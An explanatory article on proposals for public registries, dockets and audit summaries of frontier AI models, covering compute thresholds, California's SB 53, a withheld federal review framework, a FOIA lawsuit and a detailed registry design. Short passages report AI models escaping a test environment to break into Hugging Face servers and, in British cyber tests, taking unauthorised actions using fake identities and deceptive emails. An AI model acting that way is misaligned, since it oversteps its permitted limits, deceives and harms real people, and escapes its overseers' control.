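# Proposals for public registries and dockets of frontier AI models

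## What registries, dockets and audit summaries are

Registries, dockets and audit summaries are three kinds of record that lawmakers and researchers have proposed for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A registry is an official list of models, training runs or developers, with required information about each. A docket is the numbered official file of one proceeding before a public agency, containing the application, evidence, comments, objections and decision. An audit summary is a short public account of what an outside examiner found at a company. All three have long been used in other industries. Drugs and industrial chemicals have registries, nuclear reactors have licensing dockets, and publicly traded companies publish their auditors' opinions.

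The proposals for AI differ a good deal in who could read the information collected. Some would publish it online for anyone to read, while others would send much the same information to a government office that would not share it further.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, like those behind the leading chatbots. Inside, it is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the work of adjusting those numbers, again and again, until the model predicts its data well, and a training run is one such effort from start to finish. It is an industrial undertaking. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 specialised chips for 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

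Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in that work. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. There are two common ways to work out the total, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that tracks AI models, sets out both. One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the running time, by the chip's top speed, and by the share of that speed which the chips really reach (30 to 50 percent in large runs). For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the sum is

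2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion operations per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The other way is to estimate compute from the model and its training data. For the usual kind of language model, compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data × the number of passes over that data. The factor of six comes from the operations needed for each parameter and token, which are about two to run the model and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards.

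American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 training operations, some 12,000 times the figure for ImageGPT. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than that amount, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was probably the first model to exceed the threshold, in February 2025, and forecasts around 30 such models by the start of 2027. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models over time, including some that leading models have surpassed. Researchers sometimes prefer a definition that changes as models grow. Epoch AI, for example, calls a model "frontier" only if it ranked in the top five by training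 compute when it came out.

Outsiders usually have to estimate these totals, and their estimates can be very imprecise. Epoch AI classes its figure for GPT-4 as "speculative", meaning the true value may be about 31 times higher or lower. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry where developers would file a figure accurate to within 10 percent, though people outside government might never see it.

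### One model, three records

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, builds a trillion-parameter model called Heron and trains it once on 20 trillion pieces of text. The training takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so Heron is just over the threshold.

If the law creates a public registry, Alder fills in a form before releasing Heron. Anyone who looks up Heron can see the company's legal name and address, the release date, the training compute, the broad types of training data, whether outsiders can download the weights, and which safety tests Alder ran. Alder's competitors fill in the same form, so readers can compare their models. The entry doesn't show whether the tests were any good. Alder supplies all the information, so unless an official checks it, readers have to rely on Alder to have reported it accurately.

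A registry's omissions matter as much as its entries. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, concludes that these lists do not simply mirror the systems in use. Their contents depend on which bodies must report, which fields the form has, and what people actually file. The study covers government software, not frontier models, but the same seems to be true of frontier model registries. If the duty to register begins at public release, Alder could use Heron internally for months (what the literature calls internal deployment) without the model appearing on any list.

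Now suppose Alder wants to sell Heron to a state agency, which would use it to assess disability benefit claims, and the law requires a public proceeding first. The regulator opens a docket. This file comes to hold Alder's application and test results, a letter from a disability group whose members tried the system and found mistakes, Alder's reply, questions from the regulator's staff, and finally a decision with reasons. Members of the public can read the arguments and add their own while the docket is open. If someone later challenges the decision in court, the judge works largely from the same file.

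The public can take part through a procedure called notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones before it decides. US agencies routinely use it to make general rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would use it for regulations issued under the act. But for the public to comment on Heron specifically, the law has to create a proceeding that ends in a decision about Heron or one use of it. If nobody has such a decision to make, there is no proceeding to open a docket for. For example, if a second customer uses Heron to write advertisements, the benefits docket will have nothing about that use.

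An audit summary comes from a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a company against stated criteria. Alder has published a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. An outside firm spends some weeks at Alder, reads internal records, interviews staff, and compares what the company did with what it had promised. There is usually a full report, a summary of a page or two, and perhaps a redacted copy of the report, with passages removed on grounds such as trade secrecy or security. A reader of the summary might learn that Alder kept to its framework in most respects, but released one update before it had finished testing whether the model could help with biological weapons.

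The audit summary is the only one of the three records that is sure to contain a judgment by someone who has been inside the company but does not work there. Readers have to take that judgment largely on trust, because the evidence stays in the full report. The audit criteria also limit the judgment, since an auditor who checks only whether Alder followed its framework does not assess whether the framework was any good.

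### Who may read a record, and who keeps it

In all the proposals, records differ in who can read them and who holds them, two distinctions that are easy to confuse. Anyone can read some records, while only officials can read others. Either an official body or the company may hold the record, and a company typically keeps it as a page on its own website. These distinctions give four combinations, and the California statute and the federal bill together include an example of each.

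| | Open to the public | Closed to the public |
|---|---|---|
| **An official body keeps it** | The list of registered developers that the FRONTIER Act would create | Summaries of risk from internal deployment that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53 |
| **The company keeps it** | Frontier AI frameworks on developers' websites under SB 53 | The redacted passages of those frameworks, which developers must retain for five years under SB 53 |

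Government records that haven't been published may still be available on request. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request the records of federal agencies, subject to exemptions, and states have similar laws, so an unpublished document may still come out, slowly, when a journalist asks for it. Legislators can also exempt filings from these laws, so that they inform only the government. SB 53 exempts reports of safety incidents and assessments of risk from internal use from California's public records law, and the federal bill would likewise exempt the assessment reports that reach the Commerce Department. The usual reasons are commercial secrets and the worry that details of a model's dangerous abilities, or of its security, would help people who want to do harm.

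Custody of documents gets less attention than access to them, perhaps because a web page looks public enough. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification, but the statute's publication rules do not require it to keep the old version online. If the developer removes it, a reader who wants to know what the company promised last spring needs a saved copy or a web archive. An official record would normally keep the earlier filing, with its date. A list of everyone who has filed also helps readers find out who has not, which is hard to do by visiting the websites of companies they may never have heard of.

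A company's own page still carries some legal weight, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An official record can also contain little detail. The public list in the federal bill would name developers but not models, and audit summaries would go on the companies' own sites.

### Registration and licensing

Registering something means telling the state that it exists, as parents do when they register a birth. Licensing differs because the applicant, such as a surgeon, needs the state's permission, which an official can refuse.

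*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for the stricter arrangement, in which the government must approve a product before it goes ahead, as with aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. For AI, it considers requiring approval before training, before the release of a model's weights, or before customers get access through an API (the connection by which other software uses a model). McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave licensing out of their registry. They argue that methods for testing AI safety are too immature for a regulator to enforce with confidence, and that a registry should only collect information for now.

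Registration can gradually turn into licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a progression in which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later have to submit a risk assessment before each run, and in time might have to wait for approval of particular runs. Penalties can have a similar effect. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) wanted only registration at first, but they would also make it unlawful to use an unregistered model and would remove a developer from the registry for deceptive filings. Together, those two rules would let the state take a model off the market, which is a good part of what a licence is for.

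The difference between licensing and registration affects what the public gets to see. Licensing ends in a decision that people can comment on and an agency can explain, whereas registration on its own only adds an entry to a list. A proposal for public dockets therefore usually needs to include some decision-making power, while a proposal for a registry does not.

### What supporters want from a public record

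Supporters of these devices give three main reasons for them. The first is that they want somebody to hold responsible. When a company registers in the ordinary way, it has to name an agent who can receive legal papers, and McKernon and colleagues point out that this is how a lawsuit or an enforcement action starts. Hadfield and colleagues complained in 2023 that the public could not tell who was building the most powerful models, let alone who would answer for them.

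They also want evidence that does not depend on a company's goodwill. An advocate from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, argues in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that outsiders know almost nothing beyond what developers choose to say. The piece supports a bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act. With a dated public record, a journalist could compare a company's launch announcement with its earlier filing, a scientist could use reported compute instead of guessing, and a court could establish what the company had known and when. The California legislature took a similar view. In SB 53, it found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail.

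The remaining reason is to inform later regulation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's approach as putting transparency first, so that future rules can be based on evidence. A legislator who wants to regulate models with certain abilities first needs to know which models have them.

Only one of these aims, providing evidence for journalists and scientists, strictly requires publication. A confidential registry would let a regulator identify whom to pursue and give it a basis for new rules. McKernon and colleagues list four purposes for their registry, all of them the government's: monitoring, enforcement, new regulation and expertise in the civil service. The public could look up only whether a given model was registered.

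## What the public can obtain about frontier models today

In late 2026, the public can look for information about a frontier model from the company that built it or from the federal government, which has been reviewing some models before their release since June. Companies publish a good deal, though they largely decide what to disclose and how, while the government has published very little.

### What companies publish themselves

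When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which describes what the model can do, which dangers the staff tested for, and the results. A card from a leading lab can run past a hundred pages. The developer publishes its frontier AI framework before the release, so readers can compare the two documents to see whether the company did what it promised. Even where SB 53 requires a framework, the companies write both documents and decide how much detail to give.

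The best-known measure of this kind of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. They give each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and what happened after release. The average score was about 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, but the averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had added companies and changed indicators. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the big American labs scored in the middle.

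The gaps in disclosure that the index found matter more for an official record than its ranking of companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. Without knowing the training compute, outsiders often cannot check whether SB 53 covers a model. The index measures only whether companies disclose information, so a company could score well by candidly describing a dangerous model.

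Companies can disclose a lot quickly when they choose to. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By August 26 OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, independent evaluators OpenAI had invited in, published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit for federal AI records, cites the episode as an example of the prompt disclosure that safety research needs.

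The example is fair but unusual. The victim was another company, which could have disclosed the incident itself, and OpenAI chose which evaluators to let in. An unreleased model was also involved, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a reader looking for that model's card in July would probably have found none.

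### The unpublished White House framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to build a system for reviewing the most capable models. One part was a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer would ask the government whether a model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else. Selected organisations, called trusted partners, would then get the model before the public.

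Protect Democracy points out that the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The order also does not require anyone to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official said that something being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

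The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies in Washington. The companies included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Semafor reported that officials told the companies the text would stay private. Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer their models because they would not know what they were agreeing to. The officials said they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework.

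Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models (those whose weights outsiders cannot download) that show state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where officials log access in detail, and even the developer's own staff may have only limited use of it. A mix of officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge. Axios expected the framework to also include rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property.

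This gives the public some information, but it is hard to rely on. Nolan's source complained that "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" were not clearly defined, and without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework itself is vague or only the briefing was. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

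The secrecy matters more because companies may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, but in June the Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. If that is right, the government has something close to a licensing power over models, without the public file that usually comes with licensing.

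Groups on both the left and the right objected. On September 9 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent the president a letter with 28 signatories, including Public Citizen, Common Cause, and two groups that lean conservative, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that if only the largest labs know the rules, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage, and the largest labs have more chance to shape the rules in their own favour. They added that Congress was trying to write its own law without having seen the administration's version.

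### The testing centre stops publishing

The public had another federal source until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This small Commerce Department unit tests frontier models, often before release, and used to publish some of its findings. About a week after the executive order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo was relaying Wall Street Journal reporting from unnamed sources, who expected CAISI to keep testing and to share results inside the government.

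The pause was still in place in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported a plan to place three of the centre's senior officials under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

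The Journal linked the pause to fears that models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Britain has set a different limit on what it publishes. In August its AI Security Institute disclosed that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Nolan reports. The institute said the behaviour included fake identities and deceptive emails, and admitted that it had switched off key safeguards for the test. For a time, Americans could therefore learn more about American models from the British government than from their own. The disclosure also shows that at least some findings about dangerous behaviour can be published in summary.

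### Protect Democracy's request

With the framework private and CAISI silent, the remaining way to get federal records was a Freedom of Information Act request. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on limits to executive power, sent the same request to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

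Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's full text, its legal basis, and the companies taking part or under consideration. It also covered the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy asked the agencies to process the request quickly. It later told the court that the information could be out of date within weeks because each new model release meant another round of decisions under undisclosed rules.

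On August 17 the cyber office replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days because it had limited resources. Its figures give this some support. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 it received 13 requests, processed 110 and still had a backlog of 144 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). Protect Democracy appealed on August 18. The science office asked for delivery by another route, and the other two agencies missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite processing.

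Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington. The same day, it filed its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), seeking a court order for faster processing. Legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on September 30, and Protect Democracy's lawyers wanted the public to see how the programme worked before Congress decided whether to renew those protections.

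In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, documents naming the trusted partners, and records of legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. The administration's later refusal to release information seemed to go against it.

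On October 30, the cyber office, writing for all four agencies, reported that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would not release any of them, even in part. It sent a Vaughn index with its letter. This is a list, named after a 1973 court case, that describes each record an agency withholds and gives the legal reason. The fullest public account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small blog based on the letter and the index.

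| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners were cleared for early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index still shows that the rulebook for the government's review of frontier models is seven pages long. Officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished it and continued for at least six weeks afterwards. The only record the government identified for the legal authority behind both programmes was a draft executive order written before the president signed the final version. No record in the index matches the GOLD EAGLE terms.

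Twelve weeks is a quick response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Department of Education, and a record government-wide backlog in fiscal 2025. Protect Democracy used lawyers and a lawsuit to get its answer faster, but received no records. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

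### The case for withholding the framework

An agency that withholds records has to prove that it is entitled to, and a judge decides the matter without deferring to the agency, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. The cyber office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This appears to conflict with the official's description of the framework in August as unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document later, which can be lawful even after someone has requested it. But a court would want to know when and why the government classified it, particularly because officials had by then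 discussed its contents with several companies.

Exemption 3 applies where another statute already requires secrecy. Here the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields cyber threat indicators (such as the signature of an attack) and defensive measures (such as a way of blocking one) from public disclosure when companies share them with the government. Procedures that the government itself wrote do not look much like either, though some passages might.

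Exemption 5, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that a party could not obtain in a lawsuit. It lets officials argue candidly before they decide, and it protects legal advice and communications with the president. The draft executive order fits the exemption well. The exemption is harder to apply to the framework, because the administration had announced it as finished and was presenting it to outside companies. The privilege for presidential communications may be the government's best argument, because it can protect finished documents as well as drafts.

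Apart from the legal grounds, there are reasonable concerns about publishing the framework. If it describes how the government stores an unreleased model and who can access it, it could help someone steal the model. A published threshold might also help a developer keep a model just below it. Protect Democracy replies that it never asked for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, only for the procedure, including the text, the terms and how officials grant access. The 28 organisations took a similar position. Redacting details about storage would not undermine either request.

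The government's position is weakest where it claims that none of the 60 pages contains a passage it could safely release, even though reporters have already published an outline of the framework. A judge who reads the document may find sensitive material throughout, but a redacted copy seems quite possible based on what is public.

### Company secrets after Argus Leader

The 28 messages about trusted partners raise a different problem, because they involve companies' information as well as the government's. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside parties. According to the index, the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that the cyber office received for national security purposes.

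The exemption for confidential commercial information is broader than it was ten years ago. Since 1974, when companies were required to file commercial information, courts had generally let agencies withhold it only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that arose after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops took in food stamps. The Court held by six votes to three that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would have kept a requirement of genuine harm.

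Since 2016, agencies have had to foresee some harm to an interest that an exemption protects before they withhold a record, and courts disagree about what this adds to Exemption 4. Even so, a company can now make its case much more easily, by showing that it usually keeps the information private. Previously, someone had to show what a competitor could do with it.

AI labs surely keep their customer lists private, which supports the government's case for withholding the names of trusted partners. But a customer becomes a trusted partner only when officials clear it, and that clearance is the government's own act. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a similar claim about emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, reasoning that the details of a loan came from the Reserve's decision to lend and so were not obtained from the borrower. If a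 judge in Washington took the same view, Exemption 4 might not protect the names, though the government could still rely on Exemptions 1 and 3.

*Argus Leader* may matter more for future registries than for this lawsuit. The labs apparently supplied their lists voluntarily, and the appeals court in Washington had already adopted a lenient test for voluntary submissions in 1992. Until *Argus Leader*, compulsory filings still had to meet the competitive harm test, and a registry would consist of compulsory filings. If Congress made developers report their training compute without specifying who could read the reports, most could ask the agency to withhold the number because they keep it private, as the transparency index found. Some bills would rule out public access in advance, as the FRONTIER Act would for assessment reports. A legislature that wants the public to read a filing would do better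 to require publication in the statute, since a later request for the filing could easily fail.

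## What a registry entry would contain and who could read it

Both founding proposals for a registry of frontier models would give the government a great deal of information and the public very little. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who was then advising OpenAI, published the first in July 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned the idea into a detailed design.

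### The 2023 proposal

The original plan would cover models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Developers would file a description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. A secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security Department could keep the descriptions. Hadfield and colleagues thought the government might be able to start the registry under existing laws, such as export control laws. According to openparliament.ca, Hadfield later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that President Biden's executive order on AI had partly adopted the idea. The Trump administration repealed that order in January 2025.

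The argument for the plan is partly democratic. If only the companies can see how the technology is developing, executives who answer to shareholders decide alone how fast to release it and how much risk to accept. The filings would still go to officials under a duty of confidentiality, although this argument seems to favour publication. The plan deliberately differs from the draft EU AI Act, which at the time would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues allow for "sharing other information with the public", but don't list that information.

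In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) says the registry's goal is legibility, the political scientist James Scott's term for a state's ability to see what it governs. She writes that "the goal of the registration regime is not public transparency", which she leaves to other laws that a legislature could pass alongside it. She compares the registry with the tax system, in which officials see commercial details that nobody expects them to publish.

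### The fields of an entry

Under the 2024 design, developers would mostly submit facts they already have. An entry begins with the developer's legal name, tax or registration number, address and emergency contact, then gives the name and release date of each model version and whether it is still on the market. Officials could use these details to serve legal papers or to call someone during an incident. The details expose little, since company registers already hold most of them.

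The developer also reports whether users can obtain the model's weights, training data and source code. This matters in an emergency, because a company can cut off access to a closed model but cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Anyone can check whether these files are available to download, so this information is not secret.

The developer reports a model's total number of parameters, accurate to within 10 percent, and the average number active in use, because many models use only a fraction of their parameters on each piece of text. The training compute figure has to include later fine-tuning and retraining. An official can use these figures to check whether the law covers a model and to compare it with others. A competitor could use them to estimate what the model costs to build and run.

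For training data, the developer states the number of tokens to within 5 percent and ticks the types it used, such as text, labelled images of people, or genetic data. Genetic data might prompt an official to ask about biological weapons. The summary of the 2024 design also lists the data's "provenance", but the detailed recommendation leaves out the data's sources and copyright status, so even the whole entry would not show whether a company had trained on a particular book. McKernon and colleagues left these out because they expected companies to fight such a requirement hard enough to delay the registry.

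Architecture, the model's internal design, is probably the most commercially sensitive field. The developer describes the general type, the number and kinds of layers, and any important innovations, in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but not to copy it. Officials need some of this to interpret a model's size, since a small model with an efficient design can outperform a larger one. But a company can protect its design by describing it vaguely, and a registry clerk may not notice.

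On hardware, McKernon and colleagues ask for the total computing capacity of the machines that train and run the model, and the name of any cloud provider. They ask less firmly for the number and make of the chips. Officials could use these details to check the reported compute figure. They leave out data centre locations, which could help saboteurs and spies.

The security field describes how the company protects its weights, training data and source code, ideally measured against a recognised standard. It would show the government which labs a foreign state could steal from most easily. Because a leak would give the foreign state the same information, this field has the clearest case for secrecy of any in the entry.

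Developers also report the safety and capability tests they ran, the methods and results, and any successful attempts to get around the safeguards, but they do not have to run any particular test. Readers could see what each company had tested for, and might learn the most from a company that reported very little. A full account of a successful attack could show readers how to repeat it, though developers already publish many results in a safer form in system cards.

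The remaining fields cover the model's use and its monitoring after release. The developer explains in a few plain sentences what the model does, lists any other major uses found during development, and links to public documentation. It also describes how it monitors the model, including which safety indicators it watches, what level triggers a response, and when it would tell the government. After an accident, an official could compare the company's conduct with this plan. But someone who knew the trigger levels might be able to misuse the model without reaching them.

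### When a developer has to file

Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, directly or through an API. Other industries often register earlier. American drug companies file before clinical trials, and pesticide makers file before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues chose a later point because developers cannot report final compute or test results early on, and because many experimental models never reach the public. They accept that an unreleased model can do harm, for example if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing. The unreleased model involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would not have needed an entry.

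The developer would have to confirm or correct its entry twice a year. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but McKernon and colleagues thought that this schedule would burden companies without adding much and that annual updates would leave entries out of date.

Developers often release variants of the same model, and requiring a full filing for each would create too much paperwork. The design therefore groups variants into families. A new version needs a full submission only if it exceeds the family's most capable version by, for example, 20 percent in size, compute or training data, or on a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer reports only its name. Alder's fictional model Heron was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A successor trained with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP is 17 percent above Heron, so Alder reports only its name. On a literal reading of the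 rule, that successor becomes the new baseline, so a third version trained with 1.65 × 10^26 FLOP is only 18 percent higher and again needs only a name. The newest model has then used 38 percent more compute than the one described in the registry.

Fine-tuning causes a bigger problem, because it can change a model's behaviour greatly with very little compute. The 20 percent rule on dangerous abilities is meant to address this, but it relies on test scores, and developers are not required to run the tests. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

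Companies might also put every model into one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, the design requires all members of a family to have the same openness and meet the same security requirements, and a stricter rule that applies to one member applies to all. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration must go in a new family. Elsewhere the design suggests a full new submission after three years, which conflicts with the two-year limit.

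### What the public would see

In their summary, McKernon and colleagues call for a registry that is "pragmatically confidential and secure". They recommend that, at least initially, only approved people in government be able to read entries. The "sole exception" would be a search page where anyone could check whether a particular developer had registered a particular model. Each registered model would get a unique identifier, and its developer could display an official stamp.

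Heron's entry might look like this:

| Field | Public | Restricted to approved officials |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Alder has registered Heron; identifier | On the market since March |
| Developer | Name only | Tax number, address, legal structure, emergency contact |
| Openness | Nothing | Closed: no access to weights, data or source code |
| Size | Nothing | 1 trillion parameters, all active in use |
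| Compute | Nothing | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Training data | Nothing | 20 trillion tokens; boxes ticked for text and biological data |
| Architecture | Nothing | Transformer (the usual design for language models), 120 layers |
| Hardware | Nothing | Rented cloud cluster of 40,000 chips; capacity 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second; provider's name |
| Security | Nothing | Protection of weights, training data and code |
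| Evaluations | Nothing | Biological and cyber test results; two successful attacks on the safeguards, and the fixes |
| Functions | Nothing | Writes text and code; link to the public user guide |
| Monitoring | Nothing | Safety indicators, trigger levels, plan for telling the government |

Even the link to the public user guide is in the restricted column. McKernon and colleagues point out that much of the developer's basic information is also already public, but they make no exception for it.

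Their own comparisons suggest a less secretive registry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes basic information about approved drugs while protecting proprietary details, and the EU's chemicals registry publishes a substance's classification and labelling but not its full composition. An AI registry could similarly show a model's release date, openness, types of data and functions, and list the tests its developer had run, without revealing how to break its safeguards. Compute would be harder to publish because companies do regard it as a secret.

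McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything private, partly because technical details could help criminals, benefit competitors, or encourage companies to race each other. They also worry that a central store would attract hackers, and cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, discovered in 2015. They add that a private registry would be quicker to set up, raise fewer legal questions, meet less resistance from companies and attract less public scrutiny. These last advantages may be sensible tactical reasons for privacy when trying to get a law passed, but they do not show that publication would hurt anyone. The word "initially" leaves room to open the registry later, though the design sets no date or condition for doing so.

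If the search page requires visitors to type in a name, they can look up only models they have already heard of. Elsewhere the design calls for a searchable public database, which might let people browse, so that a journalist could spot an unfamiliar company. A search that finds nothing could mean either that the developer has broken the law or that the model is too small to need registration, and the public cannot see the figures that would show which.

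### Fines and the duty on business users

A developer that failed to register properly would face either a fine based on its annual turnover or a fixed daily fine. McKernon and colleagues prefer the turnover-based fine because some models come from small academic teams and others from very large companies, so no fixed sum would suit both. They do not propose a percentage. The EU's data protection law, one of their precedents, allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, that would be $400 million.

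McKernon and colleagues expect the main pressure to come from customers. Any business that uses a model large enough to need registration would have to check that its developer had registered it, or face a fine of its own. American employers already have to check that new staff may legally work, and banks have to verify their customers' identities. A phone maker that wanted Heron in its products would look it up on the search page, or check a digital certificate like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. It would probably also ask Alder to guarantee compliance in the contract. The rules for users could begin six to twelve months after the registry opened, to give businesses time to learn about them. McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting individual members of the public.

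This saves the government a lot of policing and reaches foreign developers, who would have to register to sell to American businesses. It has less force against a company that builds a powerful model and uses it only internally, since there is no customer to lose.

Hadfield says the rule could also serve as an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and businesses would have to stop using them. For this to work quickly, customers' software might need to check a model's status every time it sent a request. Hadfield leaves that design question open, along with whether a business should have to check a model that it has downloaded and runs for its own purposes.

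The stamp would prove only that Alder had filed an entry, but customers might easily take it as a sign that the government had found Heron safe. McKernon and colleagues themselves call it a "stamp of approval" in passing. They also warn that weak safety tests can similarly lead the public to believe a model is safe when nobody knows whether it is.

### Catching false entries

Officials could catch some errors with the usual formula for estimating compute from parameters and tokens. If Alder claimed that Heron had 500 billion parameters instead of a trillion, the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, half the compute Alder had reported. That gap would exceed the permitted margins of error. But if Alder also halved its compute figure, the numbers would agree, and Heron would appear to fall below the usual threshold.

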